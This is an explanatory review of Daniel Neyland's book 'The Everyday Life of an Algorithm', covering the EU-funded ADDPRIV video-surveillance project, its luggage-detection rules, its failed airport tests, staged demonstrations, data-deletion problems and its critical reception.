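# Daniel Neyland's "The Everyday Life of an Algorithm" (2019): argument and reception

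## The book, the project it follows and the argument it makes

*The Everyday Life of an Algorithm* (2019) is a short book by the sociologist Daniel Neyland about a video-surveillance system that a group of European companies and universities tried to build for an airport and a train station. The software was meant to find the few scenes that security staff needed to see, such as an unattended suitcase in a departure hall, and erase almost everything else. Its designers described the system as ethical because it would show and keep so little. Neyland observed the project for three years and was also responsible for assessing its ethics. He argues that an algorithm, an ordered set of instructions for a computer, has effects only through the everyday work of people, equipment and organisations, and that anyone who wants to hold an algorithm to account has to follow that work.

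Springer Nature published the book under its Palgrave Pivot imprint, with an open-access licence that allows anyone to download and reuse it. The copyright page gives the year as 2019, although Goldsmiths' repository record is dated 20 December 2018. The book has 151 pages and six chapters. After an introduction, Neyland covers the software's attempts to recognise people, the question of accountability, the deletion of footage, the demonstrations that the team staged for outsiders, and the search for investors. When the book came out, he was Professor of Sociology at Goldsmiths, University of London. He moved to Bristol in September 2022, according to the University of Bristol Business School, and the University of Bristol's page *Professor Daniel Neyland* now lists him as Professor of Digital Futures and academic co-director of the Bristol Digital Futures Institute. On the same page he lists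 cement, parking, signposts, malaria vaccines and speeding drivers among his past subjects.

Neyland works in science and technology studies (STS), a social science that studies how people make and use scientific facts and technologies. Researchers in STS tend to doubt that a technology has fixed properties or acts alone. They treat what it can do as the result of its relations with the people and things around it, including its users, its suppliers and the building where it stands.

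Neyland's method is ethnography, in which a researcher observes people at work closely and over a long period, often while taking part. He spent much of his research sitting in meetings. The computer scientists projected a diagram of the system onto a screen and altered it from a laptop during the discussion, while the transport companies accepted or objected to their proposals.

He also draws on ethnomethodology, the study of how people make their actions understandable to one another, which Harold Garfinkel began in the 1960s. Garfinkel held that people act in ways that competent others can see and make sense of, and he called such action "account-able". For instance, a guard reports an unattended bag in a form that colleagues will recognise as a proper report.

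### The project and its three ethical aims

Neyland's involvement began with an e-mail inviting him to join a project to develop a "smart" and "ethical" surveillance system. He gives the partners pseudonyms. TechFirm was a large technology company, SkyPort owned and ran two large city airports, and StateTrack was a state railway. The team would develop and test the system on SkyPort's and StateTrack's premises. The computer scientists came from University 1, in the United Kingdom, and University 2, in Poland, and had worked on such systems for about a decade. Consultor, a Spanish consultancy, managed the project. The European Union granted the project €2.8 million under the 7th Framework Programme, its research-funding scheme at the time.

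Neyland disguises the project, but it is easy to identify. His acknowledgements give the grant number, 261653, which the EU's research database, CORDIS, lists as ADDPRIV ("Automatic Data relevancy Discrimination for a PRIVacy-sensitive video surveillance"), a project funded under a 2010 call for security research. Zazzeri, in an entry on the website Cyberwatching.eu, dates the project from 1 February 2011 to 31 March 2014. McCarthy, O'Mahony and Neyland wrote one of its official documents, the 82-page *Report assessing the likely impact of this system on end user organisations* (2014).

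The coordinator had written three ethical aims into the bid for funding:

1. to show operators less video, by putting only "relevant" images in front of them;
2. to store less video, by automatically deleting the footage that was not relevant, perhaps 95% of the total;
3. to develop no new algorithms and no new surveillance networks.

These were meant to answer familiar complaints about cameras in public places. The project explains its reasons in CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, which includes an estimate that less than 1% of stored surveillance footage is of any use in preventing, detecting or prosecuting crime. The summary also cites studies of control rooms in which operators watched members of minorities more closely for reasons unrelated to their behaviour. The partners reasoned that if software chose the images, the operators' prejudices would have less influence. That reasoning assumes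 that the software's choices would be sound and unbiased.

The third aim fits badly with the official record. In the objective that CORDIS published for ADDPRIV, the partners promised to develop algorithms to browse, identify and retrieve images of suspicious people across a network of cameras, and the final summary refers to "novel algorithms" running on existing networks. The difference depends partly on which component is meant. The software for detecting events grew out of an earlier EU project, and in the first meetings the computer scientists expected to "drop in" ready-made rules and code. The software for following one person from camera to camera was new. The promise therefore described at most one part of the system.

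Consultor's coordinator had wanted Neyland to oversee the ethics of the technology and give an at least partly independent assessment. Neyland proposed to do this as an ethnographer. He told the partners that it might be hard to anticipate what would count as the ethics of the system at the start or from a position wholly outside, so it made more sense to study the development as it happened and raise ethical questions along the way. He had considered the two traditional kinds of assessment, consequentialist, which judges a technology by its results, and deontological, which measures it against a set of principles. He thought either would require him to treat the technology as settled while the team was still changing it.

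The partners asked how someone inside the project could judge it from outside. Neyland proposed to show the unfinished system to other audiences, arrange meetings with potential critics, and set up an ethics board of outsiders to whom he would report. The partners accepted this without quite defining his job. The arrangement gave him access that critics of surveillance seldom get, but it also means that readers of the book depend on a single participant for both the observations and the ethical judgement.

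### Power and the algorithmic drama

Neyland criticizes other writers on algorithms, and journalists even more, for producing an "algorithmic drama", a phrase he shares with Malte Ziewitz, who edited a 2016 journal issue on the subject. In the drama, algorithms are both powerful and unknowable. They decide who gets a job interview or which streets the police patrol, and outsiders cannot read them, often because their commercial value depends on secrecy. Jaton and Vinck (2022), in *Politicizing algorithms by other means*, describe the drama as a loop. Algorithms appear powerful, so people want to regulate them, but they turn out to be inscrutable, which makes them appear more powerful and renews the demand for regulation. In their view, advances in machine learning have only strengthened the loop.

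Neyland complains that such stories leave out what the algorithm consists of, who made it, and how it comes to have any effect. So he prints an algorithm, a short set of IF-THEN rules that the surveillance system was meant to use to classify a piece of luggage as abandoned and send an alert. Anyone can follow the rules, but they have no effect when they are only printed on a page.

Neyland compares the luggage rules with instructions in his own house: two Lego manuals, a passport form and a booklet for the heating system. According to the booklet, the pressure in his boiler is too high, and he has known this all week without doing anything about it. The booklet requires him to act, but whether anything happens depends on him, on the boiler and on how well he understands the diagram. Neyland likewise asks who or what the luggage rules require to act, and what has to happen before those requirements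 are met.

Neyland therefore separates two notions of power that he finds mixed together in the literature. In the traditional notion, an algorithm holds power and uses it to bring about effects. The other notion derives from Michel Foucault, for whom power exists only when it is exercised, through many relations at once, so no single party holds it. An example of this second kind is a person coming to understand their own life through the data companies hold about them, since no single party has made them do so.

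Neyland rejects the first notion, at least for the algorithm he studied. He argues that crediting the luggage rules with the power to produce an alert means skipping every step in between: the design of the rules, the cameras and the software that handles their pictures, and the operators who decide whether to respond. Each of these can add further requirements or change what happens next. He keeps the second notion, with some caution, as a guide to what a researcher should trace. His argument concerns where to look for the source of algorithms' effects and does not imply that algorithms are harmless.

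Few would dispute that written rules do nothing by themselves, and the writers whom Neyland criticises could reply that they meant algorithms in working systems, with the cameras and staff already attached. But that reply concedes that the power belongs to the whole system, so a critic would still have to show which part of it produced a given effect, and reading the code will not settle that. Neyland says that studying abandoned luggage will not directly explain the algorithms used in finance, dating or war, though he hopes it gives research on them a starting point.

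### Three questions about everyday life

To study the steps in between, Neyland turns to the sociology of everyday life, but finds that its classic authors showed little interest in machines. Erving Goffman treats technologies as props, and Henri Lefebvre thought it "pointless to dwell on equipment and techniques". Neyland therefore draws on two other sources.

Neyland draws on the French sociologist Bruno Latour, who wrote in 1992 about an automatic door closer. Latour described three ways in which the device takes part in social life. People made it, it replaces a person who would otherwise have to shut the door, and it "prescribes back" by requiring a certain strength and ease of movement from anyone who is to use the door comfortably. Neyland means to study the luggage software in the same way, asking how people made it, whose work it replaces, and what it requires of the travellers in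 front of the cameras. He adds a warning from his earlier work with Steve Woolgar that such prescriptions are never secure. An engineer may hope that a device will control how people behave, but people work around it, and devices break.

The other source is Melvin Pollner's 1974 study of speeding cases in American courts. If the evidence in a case supports two speeds, such as 30 and 60 miles an hour, the court assumes that the car cannot have been doing both. It has to accept one speed and dismiss the other, and people then act on the accepted speed as fact. Pollner examined who takes responsibility in this process, which materials count, and how a disputable claim becomes an ordinary feature of the world. Neyland sees a parallel in the surveillance system, which had to classify a patch of moving video as either a person or a piece of luggage, and as either worth an alert or not. Such a decision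 might become routine for the software's developers but might still matter a good deal to the traveller it concerned.

Neyland draws from this material the three questions that run through the book. He calls them "analytical sensibilities", by which he means a direction for the inquiry that is looser than a method and that he can later doubt.

Neyland asks how algorithms participate in the everyday. He treats the software as one participant among others and examines what part it gets in the ordinary work of a control room. In principle, he gives it the same standing as the human participants. This is only a rule for starting the inquiry, so it doesn't conflict with his denial that algorithms hold power. It keeps him from deciding in advance which participant brought about an effect.

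The system had to identify people and bags in the camera footage. Its designers built models of what a person looks like, and the software then assembled "human-shaped objects", their term for moving shapes that it classified as probably people. Neyland had expected the software to compose everyday life in this way, but he was surprised that the models also had to fit distances in centimetres, walking speeds and the angles of real cameras. Otherwise, an alert could not lead a guard back to an actual bag. He concludes that the software had to both compose everyday life and grasp a world that was already there.

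Neyland asks how, and to what extent, the algorithmic *becomes* the everyday, which is Pollner's problem applied to the airport. The software's way of sorting people and things would become the everyday if staff relied on it as they rely on the departure boards. In Neyland's account, this never happened because the airport tests went too badly.

Neyland applies the same reasoning to accountability, by which he means being open to question by the people a system affects, or by those who speak for them. Publishing the luggage rules provides limited transparency and tells a passenger almost nothing about why an alert went out. He thought a formal audit would not be much better, because an auditor would have had to freeze the experiments and ignore the team's uncertainties to produce a tidy report. Researchers on auditing have long warned that such exercises turn into rituals. Neyland instead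 proposed joining two senses of accountability, as he also did in a 2016 article, *Bearing Account-able Witness to the Ethical Algorithmic System*. He would first study account-ability in Garfinkel's sense, meaning how the software and its operators together produced a sensible account of what was happening in the station. He would then present his findings to the ethics board, whose members could question them on behalf of the people the cameras might one day film.

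## The abandoned-luggage detector, from written rules to airport tests

Neyland tries out his argument on the rules for abandoned luggage, which he follows from the printed page to an airport hall. The rules set four conditions for an alert:

1. IF the software finds an object in the monitored area and classifies it as luggage;
2. IF that object is separate from a human-shaped object;
3. IF the two are further apart than a set distance;
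4. IF they stay apart for longer than a set time;

THEN the system sends an alert to the security staff.

Neyland gives sample limits of 2 or 10 metres and 30 seconds or 1 minute. Suppose a traveller puts down a suitcase and walks away at about 1.25 metres a second. With the lower limits, she passes 2 metres after 1.6 seconds, and if she does not come back, the alert goes out 30 seconds later. Another traveller leaves his case, walks 5 metres to a departure board, reads it for 45 seconds and returns. He causes a false alert because he is more than 2 metres away for about 50 seconds. Higher limits can prevent false alerts like this, but they delay real ones. At 10 metres and 1 minute, the man causes no alert, but the alert for the woman's suitcase goes out 68 seconds after she walks away instead of about 32.

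All this assumes that the software has already sorted the shapes in the video into suitcases and people.

### Sorting people from luggage

The computer scientists had hoped to "drop in" their existing rules and code partly to avoid altering them. Various colleagues at the two universities had written the code over the years, and the people now on the project knew only parts of it.

The hope failed because the code depended on the places where it had to run. The airport and the station had a mixture of old and new cameras, some of them high-definition, which sent video at different frame rates. The team needed an extra component, the media proxy, to even out the video before any rule could apply to it. It also had to work out again what would count as a person or a suitcase in these buildings. The official record on CORDIS supports Neyland's account, reporting that the partners spent "big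 efforts" on adapting the detection algorithms they had taken over from INDECT, an earlier EU project.

The computer scientists talked about "elegance" when they had to choose between methods. The word surprised Neyland, who associated it with fashion or furniture. He interprets it using Ian Glynn, who wrote in 2010 that elegant solutions in science are concise, persuasive and satisfying. In the project, a concise method used little processing power, which mattered because the software had to sort all the video from a busy building as it came in. The method also had to be accurate enough to persuade the partners and satisfy its future users' needs, but the team didn't want the software to do more than was needed.

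By this standard, the team ruled out recognising people by their faces, their irises or the way they walked. These methods might have identified individuals convincingly, but they required people to keep still in a controlled space for a few seconds. Airports make money by moving passengers quickly towards the shops. The computer scientists joked about rebuilding the airport instead, with higher ceilings, uniform floors and lighting, and narrow passages to channel the crowd.

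The team began with background subtraction, a standard technique in video analysis. They mapped the empty airport and station so that the software could ignore walls and other fixed features and treat anything else as an object to classify. Mapping took a lot of time and computing, but the team could do it in advance and only had to repeat it when the building changed, such as when a shop got a new front or the airport rearranged the entrance to security.

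To classify whatever remained, the computer scientists built models of the likely height, width and edges of a person, and others for luggage, cleaners' trolleys and signposts. The software found an object's edges with what Neyland calls a "200-point vector analysis" and assigned the object to the model those edges suggested. This classification was quick but provisional, and a later step, or an operator who saw the picture, might correct it.

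The software then had to establish whether each object was moving. It drew a rectangle, called a bounding box, around the object and attached data on its size, position, direction and speed. Boxes were good enough for the system's other two alerts, for people walking the wrong way and people entering forbidden areas, but too coarse for luggage. The luggage rule depends on the moment when a traveller and her suitcase separate, and a rectangle around the traveller can easily include the suitcase beside her. For luggage, the team therefore used a pixel mask, which follows an object's outline closely. The mask needed more time and processing power, but the team accepted this loss of concision to get a result that its partners would find persuasive. When a bag met all the conditions, the software coloured it red and sent the image to the operators.

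Most of the people filmed in these first experiments were project members. The results suggested that the system was feasible, and the work continued.

### The airport test

The team first ran the full system on live video for an airport's surveillance operators. Neyland does not name the airport, but CORDIS lists the two test sites as Milan's Linate airport and Villaverde Alto, a commuter station in Madrid. At Linate, the project used nine cameras in the arrivals area.

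The computer scientists wanted to compare the new system with the existing one in the same place and over the same hours. They hoped to show that software could display and store less video and still find at least as many suspicious items. The operators estimated that in 6 hours they would flag about 6 pieces of luggage that might turn out to be lost or abandoned. The team ran the software for the 6 hours before the operators came to see it, and it flagged 2,654 items.

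That is one alert about every 8 seconds, far more than anyone could check, so staff could not have worked with the software. The computer scientists assumed that about 2,648 of the alerts were wrong, which is the total minus the expected 6. This figure is generous to the software because it assumes that the alerts included every item the operators would have flagged. Neyland does not say how many suspicious bags were in the hall that day, so the number the software missed is unknown.

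The team had no time to investigate the errors before the operators arrived, and had to give the operators' manager the total as it stood. Later, the computer scientists checked a random sample of the alerts. The software had flagged shiny surfaces and parts of walls as abandoned luggage, along with two people hugging and someone reading the departure board. The walls were especially puzzling because they were on the map of the empty building, so the software should have subtracted them.

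Other errors were easier to explain. In one picture, a person's body did not contrast with the background, so the software picked out only the head. It classified the head as a whole person and, because the head was small, placed this imaginary person farther away, in a forbidden area. Neyland writes that the team never resolved some of the problems. The partners were more positive in their official summary, reporting that they had identified and solved several issues at Linate.

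The luggage rule worked as written even when the software classified a wall as luggage, because the wall had no owner beside it and never moved, and so met the remaining conditions. Anyone who inspected only the printed rule would have found nothing wrong with it. This is good evidence for Neyland's claim that an algorithm's effects depend on the equipment and work around it, and it supports his doubts about publishing rules as a form of accountability. It is weaker evidence about the systems that worry the writers he criticises, since organisations already use many of those, and this one failed before anyone relied on it.

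### Demonstrations for three audiences

In their funding bid, the partners had promised to demonstrate the system to ethics experts, to the staff who might use it and to the funders. Neyland had already shown it to academics, data protection officers, politicians and civil liberties groups, and had held sessions at three conferences. Because passengers had not consented to appear, he used recordings in which project members acted out the suspicious behaviour, and he told his audiences this. They also watched recordings of the software's responses, including the few seconds of video before and after an alert. He believed these gave a more or less realistic picture of what the system could do.

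After the airport test, Neyland asked the computer scientists about those recordings. They told him they could manage the system's accuracy by controlling the footage. The software worked best at 15 frames a second, with a high camera, steady lighting and no shiny floor. It made more mistakes with crowds, sunshine and large amounts of luggage. Neyland had unknowingly shown his expert audiences the system at its best, so they had discussed the ethics of a system that worked much better than the real one. He had wanted to give them the airport results as well, because he did not think the system's accuracy could be cleanly separated from its ethics.

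The partners then met to decide what to show the funders. One of the computer scientists said that the system did not work well enough and proposed using recorded data. Nobody replied. The same person asked the coordinator, "do you want to tell the truth?", and again nobody answered. Eventually the coordinator decided on a live demonstration at the airport and a recorded, "idealised" one for the train station. The project had promised to include both sites. The team would tell the funders that it had not had enough time to switch the system from one site to the other.

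For the station, the team planned to use footage only from the best-placed cameras, at quiet times, with one kind of floor and one kind of lighting. It would also record the software's responses, and could keep recording until it had a series without mistakes. Project members thought using recorded footage alone would be more honest, because the software would then at least be processing scenes whose outcome nobody had selected. In the end they used both recorded footage and recorded responses.

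The live demonstration was harder to control. The coordinator wanted it to include abandoned luggage, which he called the "king" of event detection, because the computer scientists and funders considered it the most complex event to detect. Airport staff came across an unattended bag only about once an hour, so the team arranged for an employee in plain clothes to leave one. They chose the late morning or early afternoon, when fewer people would walk between the camera and the bag.

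A computer scientist then suggested that a more colourful bag might stand out better from the background. A colleague offered to wrap one in an orange high-visibility vest, but the coordinator thought this would look suspicious at the final review. They wrapped a bag in yellow printed paper instead, but the results were about as disappointing as before.

The choice of location helped more, because the software seemed to detect the bag every time in one small part of the airport. The computer scientists guided the employee to the exact spot by telephone until the team realised that the funders would notice a long call during the demonstration. The team discussed putting tape on the floor where the camera would not show it. After two days of rehearsal, the employee could consistently leave the bag in the right place and make it look natural.

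At the last meeting before the demonstration, Neyland pointed out that these plans were hard to reconcile with accountability and transparency. Most of the team supported making the event more open because this was a research project. They agreed to tell the funders that the scene was staged and that the person with the bag worked for the airport, and to give the employee instructions in front of the funders. Neyland, acting as the project's ethicist, changed an event he was also there to observe.

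Neyland claims only that the team "perhaps" achieved a degree of integrity. The disclosures he lists concern the employee and the staged drop. He mentions none about the search for a spot where the software worked or the selection behind the station recording, although both would have mattered more to a funder judging the software.

### Integrity and fake art

Neyland uses two dictionary senses of "integrity", having strong moral principles and being whole, to ask what has to hold together if an audience is to believe a demonstration. He builds partly on the sociologist of science Harry Collins, who wrote in 1988 about a public test in which a flask for carrying nuclear waste survived a train crash. The spectators had not seen the failed rehearsals or the judgements behind the test, so they could take the flask's survival as proof that it would survive any future accident. The luggage demonstration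 similarly encouraged its audience to generalise from one bag in one carefully chosen spot to any bag in the airport.

Neyland's main comparison is with fake art. A forged painting must look convincing and also appear to have a past, with earlier sales, entries in auction catalogues and dust of the right age. A buyer who compares the painting with the catalogue should find that they agree, without noticing that someone has worked to make them agree. Garfinkel called this kind of trusted match between what a thing appears to be and what people make of it a "relation of undoubted correspondence". In the surveillance project, the alert on the screen had to match everyday life in the station in the same way. A funder who accepted the match would see no need to check the station.

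Neyland examines several aspects of the match. Material integrity concerns whether the things on show, such as the bag and the footage, are what the audience takes them for. Visual integrity requires that the software classify the scene correctly and that suitable witnesses see it do so. Moral integrity concerns the people who stage the event or vouch for it, as well as the project's promise of more ethical surveillance. Damage to one kind of integrity can weaken the others. For example, a funder who noticed tape on the floor might doubt the detection and then the team's motives.

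Neyland argues that it would be wrong to treat the demonstrations simply as deception. His approach does bring out differences that asking only whether the system worked would hide, such as the difference between choosing the footage and choosing the software's responses too. Research funders also know that a prototype may need help, and Neyland cites Wally Smith's work on audiences who willingly suspend disbelief at demonstrations. But audiences can make that allowance only if they know roughly what help the prototype has had. The coordinator proposed citing a lack of time to explain the station recording, just after a colleague had said that the system did not work well enough, which comes close to deception in the ordinary sense.

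### Abandoned-object detection in 2025 and 2026

The book's figures describe a prototype from the early 2010s and don't show how accurate current software is. Newer systems produce a much smaller share of false alerts, but they still make some of the same mistakes. The French Comité d'évaluation, in *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025), assessed the algorithmic cameras that France tested around the Paris 2024 Olympics. During the Games, the railway company SNCF received 270 alerts for abandoned objects, of which 168 were false. Station furniture caused 94 of the false alerts, and reflections, puddles and lighting caused 35. Another 81 alerts correctly identified cleaning equipment, which didn't concern security staff, so SNCF considered only 21 alerts relevant. RATP, which runs the Paris metro, counted 42 correct alerts and 151 false ones,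 and found 2 useful in practice. The software sometimes classified people sitting or standing still, including homeless people, as abandoned objects. The operators rarely measured how many events the software missed. The Sénat, the upper house of the French parliament, found the results of the whole trial too limited to justify either making the cameras permanent or abandoning them. Research on the problem is also narrow. According to *VSCD* (2026), a paper on detecting changes between videos, methods for finding abandoned objects usually compare two videos in which the camera follows the same path, forwards or backwards, and often look for only one object.

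## What became of the project's ethical aims

The software was meant to pick out the few scenes that mattered, such as those showing abandoned luggage, so that operators would have less to watch and the system could erase the rest. The partners had also promised to do this with existing algorithms. To fulfil these promises, the team then had to develop a screen, a search tool and a procedure for erasing files.

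### Showing operators less video

The computer scientists took the first aim almost literally and designed a screen that showed no video until someone asked for it. *Something and Nothing* (Neyland 2018) describes the plan to replace a control room's bank of screens with a single monitor that would display a line of text, such as "abandoned luggage alert". The operator could click on the text to watch a few seconds of video, then tag the clip as relevant or irrelevant. The system would keep relevant clips and erase irrelevant ones. The team expected operators to see between 1% and 5% of the footage.

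The operators and their managers complained as soon as they saw the design. A picture of a suitcase with a red box around it did not show who had left it, where that person had come from or where they had gone next. Neyland explains that operators ignored most of what they saw, because most scenes were what they appeared to be. Their skill lay in noticing the exceptions and working out what was going on, and they relied on the surrounding images to do this, which the new screen left out.

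The computer scientists from the British university responded with Route Reconstruction, which they had been developing in an earlier project. It estimated where a person or bag was before and after an alert. The team had compiled a database of the routes people usually took through the building and the average time they needed to walk between cameras. When the software found a suitcase and the person who had left it, it used this database and the person's speed to work out which camera the person had probably passed earlier, and when. It then searched that stretch of video for a human-shaped object of the same size, and tried other routes if it found none. The operator received several possible matches, which the computer scientists called the "children" of the first image, and tagged each as relevant or irrelevant until the route looked right. The computer scientists called the resulting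 series of clips a "sausage". According to the partners' final summary on CORDIS, the software also compared people's appearance and ranked the candidates.

Comparing sizes was difficult because a person near a camera fills more of the picture than the same person farther away. The team therefore measured the space in front of each camera and used the camera's position, angle and zoom to convert pixels into centimetres. The conversion required eleven coefficients.

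Route Reconstruction met the operators' objection, but it made the first aim harder to defend. To show operators less video, the system had to hold measurements of the building, a database of popular routes, and the size, speed and direction of the people who walked past the cameras. It also had to keep all the footage for a time, since nobody could know which passer-by would matter after a later alert. In the final summary, the partners nevertheless credit Route Reconstruction with significantly reducing the personal data "collected and viewed" by operators. Operators plausibly viewed less, because following a sausage of clips takes less watching than searching through hours of recordings. But the claim that less data was collected is implausible, because the cameras filmed as much as before and the software added new records about the people in the pictures.

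### When a changed algorithm becomes a new one

The promise to develop no new algorithms also became doubtful. The computer scientists called their event-detection software "learning" algorithms and told Neyland that these had to run through "10s of hours" of video from the airport and station while the team reviewed the mistakes. When the software kept classifying the glare on a polished floor as luggage, someone had to develop the code further. Neyland told the project's ethics board that "learning" consisted of this kind of work. The board discussed how much an algorithm could change before it counted as new, but never settled the question.

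The answer depends on the purpose of the promise, which Neyland writes was to address worries about the spread of algorithmic surveillance. On that reading, the age of the code matters less than whether it lets the system's owners do something they couldn't do before. Following one person from camera to camera gives them new power over passengers, even if the computer scientists had begun the software in an earlier project, while teaching the luggage detector to ignore a shiny floor does not.

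### Two kinds of accountability

Neyland had to make this changing system open to question. His doubts about audits draw partly on Michael Power, who argued in 1997 that audits can distort an organisation's goals. The project gave him a more practical reason for doubt, because an auditor who visited one month would have described a different system from one who came later. For a while none of the components worked together, partly because one partner was using obsolete communication protocols. Resolving that took 114 e-mails and four long conference calls in a single month.

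Neyland was also reluctant to judge an unfinished system against fixed principles, but the project had a list of them. In the final summary on CORDIS, the partners describe an "ethics scoreboard" of ten legal and six ethical principles, which they completed after discussions at the first two board meetings and used in the assessment. Neyland does not discuss the scoreboard in the book. The partners also write that a single set of principles is not appropriate, because the ethical issues vary with how people set up and use a system. They reconcile this with the scoreboard by calling it a starting point that needs constant updating. Neyland's contrast between fixed principles and continuing observation seems too sharp, since the project used both.

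Neyland himself proposed connecting account-ability with accountability. When an operator opens an alert, recognises an abandoned bag and calls a guard, the software and the operator together produce an account that colleagues can act on. This account doesn't help a passenger who objects to the alert and wants to question the system.

Neyland thought critics would ask better questions if they knew in detail how the system produced such accounts. For example, a critic who has read only the luggage rules can ask whether 30 seconds is long enough, but one who knows how Route Reconstruction works can ask what happens to the record of a traveller's height and walking speed.

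Neyland tried to put this into practice through the ethics board. Its members included officials from the Irish and Spanish data protection authorities, two academics who studied privacy, and Jan Philipp Albrecht, a Member of the European Parliament who was working on the EU's new data protection law. Neyland counts two members from civil liberties groups, but CORDIS lists only one, Charles Farrier of No CCTV. The board met three times, first about ten months into the project, and at each meeting Neyland presented his latest findings on how the system interpreted the airport and station. The members' questions went back to the team and into public reports.

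At the first meeting, the data protection officials asked whether the system needed more prior data than existing systems, whether it profiled people, and how long it would keep the features of someone an operator had tagged as a suspect. The computer scientists responded by preventing anyone from loading prior data into the system, such as the dimensions of a person to be tracked. They also decided that the system should erase metadata, the descriptive records attached to the video, along with the video, so that no individual profiles could build up.

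These restrictions were useful, and they support Neyland's claim that knowing a system in detail leads to better questions. But the board's influence had limits. Neyland gives no example of it stopping a feature, and some of its members' concerns had no technical remedy. One civil liberties representative worried that people would struggle to find "legitimate forms of resistance" to systems they could no longer see.

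One of the data protection officials asked, "What is Daniel's role? How can he ensure he remains impartial?" Neyland accepted that this was a problem. The board depended heavily on his descriptions, so he could lead its members to think that the system had met its aims or failed them. He responded by bringing as much as possible into the meetings, including the computer scientists, the transport companies and the technology, so that the members could compare different views. This made the board less dependent on him, but even an impartial ethicist who lacked the computer scientists' expertise could have shown outside experts the same flattering recordings.

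### Storing less and proving it

The second aim required the system to erase perhaps 95% of the video, and the partners disagreed about what counted as erasing it. On most computers, deleting a file removes only the entry used to locate it and leaves the data in place. The computer scientists favoured this method because it was standard, readily available and, in their word, elegant. The ethics board wanted something more thorough. Consultor, the consultancy that managed the project, agreed because it hoped to sell the system, and with the board's support it decided that the system should overwrite the data. The team set the storage period at 24 hours, a compromise between the board's wish for early deletion and the operators' need to reconstruct routes after an alert.

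The team designed an erase module with three parts:

1. The scheduler listed the files to erase, with a start and end point for each session, and put them in a queue.
2. The eraser overwrote the files and checked the result against the scheduler's list.
3. The log generator recorded the file names, the time taken and the method of overwriting.

An administrator could then read the log, compare the amount erased with the amount of video that passed through the system on an average day, and look for leftover traces.

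In live tests at the airport, the deletion module failed to collect all the video and metadata. Pieces of video known as orphan frames remained on the system, and the log recorded repeated partial failures. The leftover metadata also undermined the protection against profiling that the ethics board had obtained. The computer scientists could not get secure deletion to work automatically. They could either erase everything automatically with the ordinary, insecure method or corrupt the files by hand, which was more thorough but took more work.

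Neyland does not say how many frames the system failed to delete, and the number matters more for storage than for privacy. A system that misses one frame in a million still saves nearly all the intended space, but that frame may show a recognisable person who was told, in effect, that no picture of them remained.

Even a perfect log would have left some doubt that the video was gone. Proving that a picture no longer exists means searching everywhere a copy or fragment might be, and the search may miss a place. The log covers only the files that the eraser received, so a frame that the scheduler never listed would not appear in it. Comparing the log's total with an average day's would not reveal a few missing frames, because the amount of video varies. Adding more detail to the log doesn't solve the problem, since a very full description of the erased material would preserve some of what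 the system was meant to destroy. Neyland compares the difficulty to the number zero, which stands for nothing but still has a function in arithmetic. The sociologists Kevin Hetherington and Nick Lee call such a thing a "blank figure", because it is both present and absent and disturbs the order it belongs to.

In Neyland's account, the orphan frames turned the proof of deletion into a continuing record of failure. This is accurate but understates the log's value. The partners knew that deletion was incomplete partly because they had built a tool that could detect it. If they had chosen ordinary deletion, most of the video might have stayed on the disks without the record showing any failure.

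Deletion also depended on the earlier decision about what was relevant. A false alert would keep harmless footage until an operator had reviewed it, and the airport test produced 2,654 alerts in 6 hours. If the system missed an event that should have triggered an alert, it would treat the footage as irrelevant and erase what might later be evidence.

### From technical performance to regulatory compliance

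Consultor had a commercial reason to care about deletion. The EU was replacing its 1995 data protection directive with what became the General Data Protection Regulation, and the drafts included a right to have personal data erased. In 2010 an advisory group of European data protection authorities had also proposed requiring organisations to show that they followed the rules. A machine that erased data and produced proof of the erasure would appeal to companies that had to comply.

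After the tests, the coordinators could not easily sell the system on its performance. Neyland writes in the article that they turned from proving that the system could delete to proving that deletion had a market value. They made the case in a document for investors called the Exploitation Report, using industry studies they had bought and figures they found online. They forecast that the market for analysing surveillance video would grow by 15.6% a year between 2010 and 2016, to about 2.4 times its original size. The governments they considered most promising accounted for 17.59% of the video surveillance market. Transport companies accounted for another 11%, a share of the market they expected to grow by 13.39% a year. They favoured Europe and Canada, where interest in privacy was growing, over the United States, where they thought the market was saturated. They also ranked 44 competitors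 and described all their systems as inferior.

The coordinators tried to turn each likely objection into a reason to invest. Governments were cutting their budgets, so they would want to spend less on storage. New surveillance systems attracted criticism over privacy, and this one offered a response. The coordinators left the poor technical results out of the report. They presented transport companies as customers who might care about privacy, although Neyland had noticed the project's own transport partners losing interest in it.

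The project's promotional leaflet was similarly confident. In it, ADDPRIV promised the "secure and timely deletion of irrelevant data" and said it was "empirically proven" that less than 1% of surveillance images are useful for detecting crime or as evidence. In the final summary, the partners called a similar figure an estimate.

Neyland analyses the Exploitation Report using the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea of performativity. A performative statement brings about what it describes, as when someone says "I declare this meeting open". The sociologist Donald MacKenzie applied the idea to finance, where traders who rely on a model can move prices towards its predictions. The coordinators' forecasts might have worked similarly, because investors who believed in the system's future could supply the money to create it. Neyland also compares the coordinators, who sorted the world into regions,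 customers and competitors, to the software, which sorted a departure hall into people and luggage.

Neyland concludes that market work is part of an algorithm's everyday life and that systems like this one would not endure without it. His evidence shows that the coordinators attempted such work, but not that they succeeded, since he names no investor who accepted the offer. He also writes that the algorithms might live on in the computer scientists' later research, as they had for a decade before the project, which suggests that software can last for years without customers. The turn to compliance also left the technical problem unsolved, because a company that bought the system to meet its legal duty to erase data would still need the erasing to work.

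### The official account of the results

The EU's public description of the project, CORDIS's *Enhancing security and privacy of surveillance cameras*, is much more favourable than the book. It describes a system that can "automatically, accurately and reliably" identify relevant information and securely erase the rest, and says that the partners "implemented and validated" their solutions in real-life scenarios.

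The claim about accuracy is hard to reconcile with Neyland's account. The partners may have improved the software after the airport test, but in the last weeks before the final demonstration, the luggage detector still worked consistently in only one small part of the airport. "Validated" could be true in the weak sense that the partners tried the system in real buildings, but most readers would take it to mean the system passed.

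The two accounts agree that the partners built the event detectors, Route Reconstruction and the three-part erase module. A research project can deliver all of these before they work well together. The partners also produced 45 publications and presentations, a measure that matters to research funders, when they had promised 41. The final summary is not uniformly positive, since the partners mention "ongoing challenges" in its section on ethics. They also argue there against reducing ethics to privacy, in terms very close to Neyland's own.

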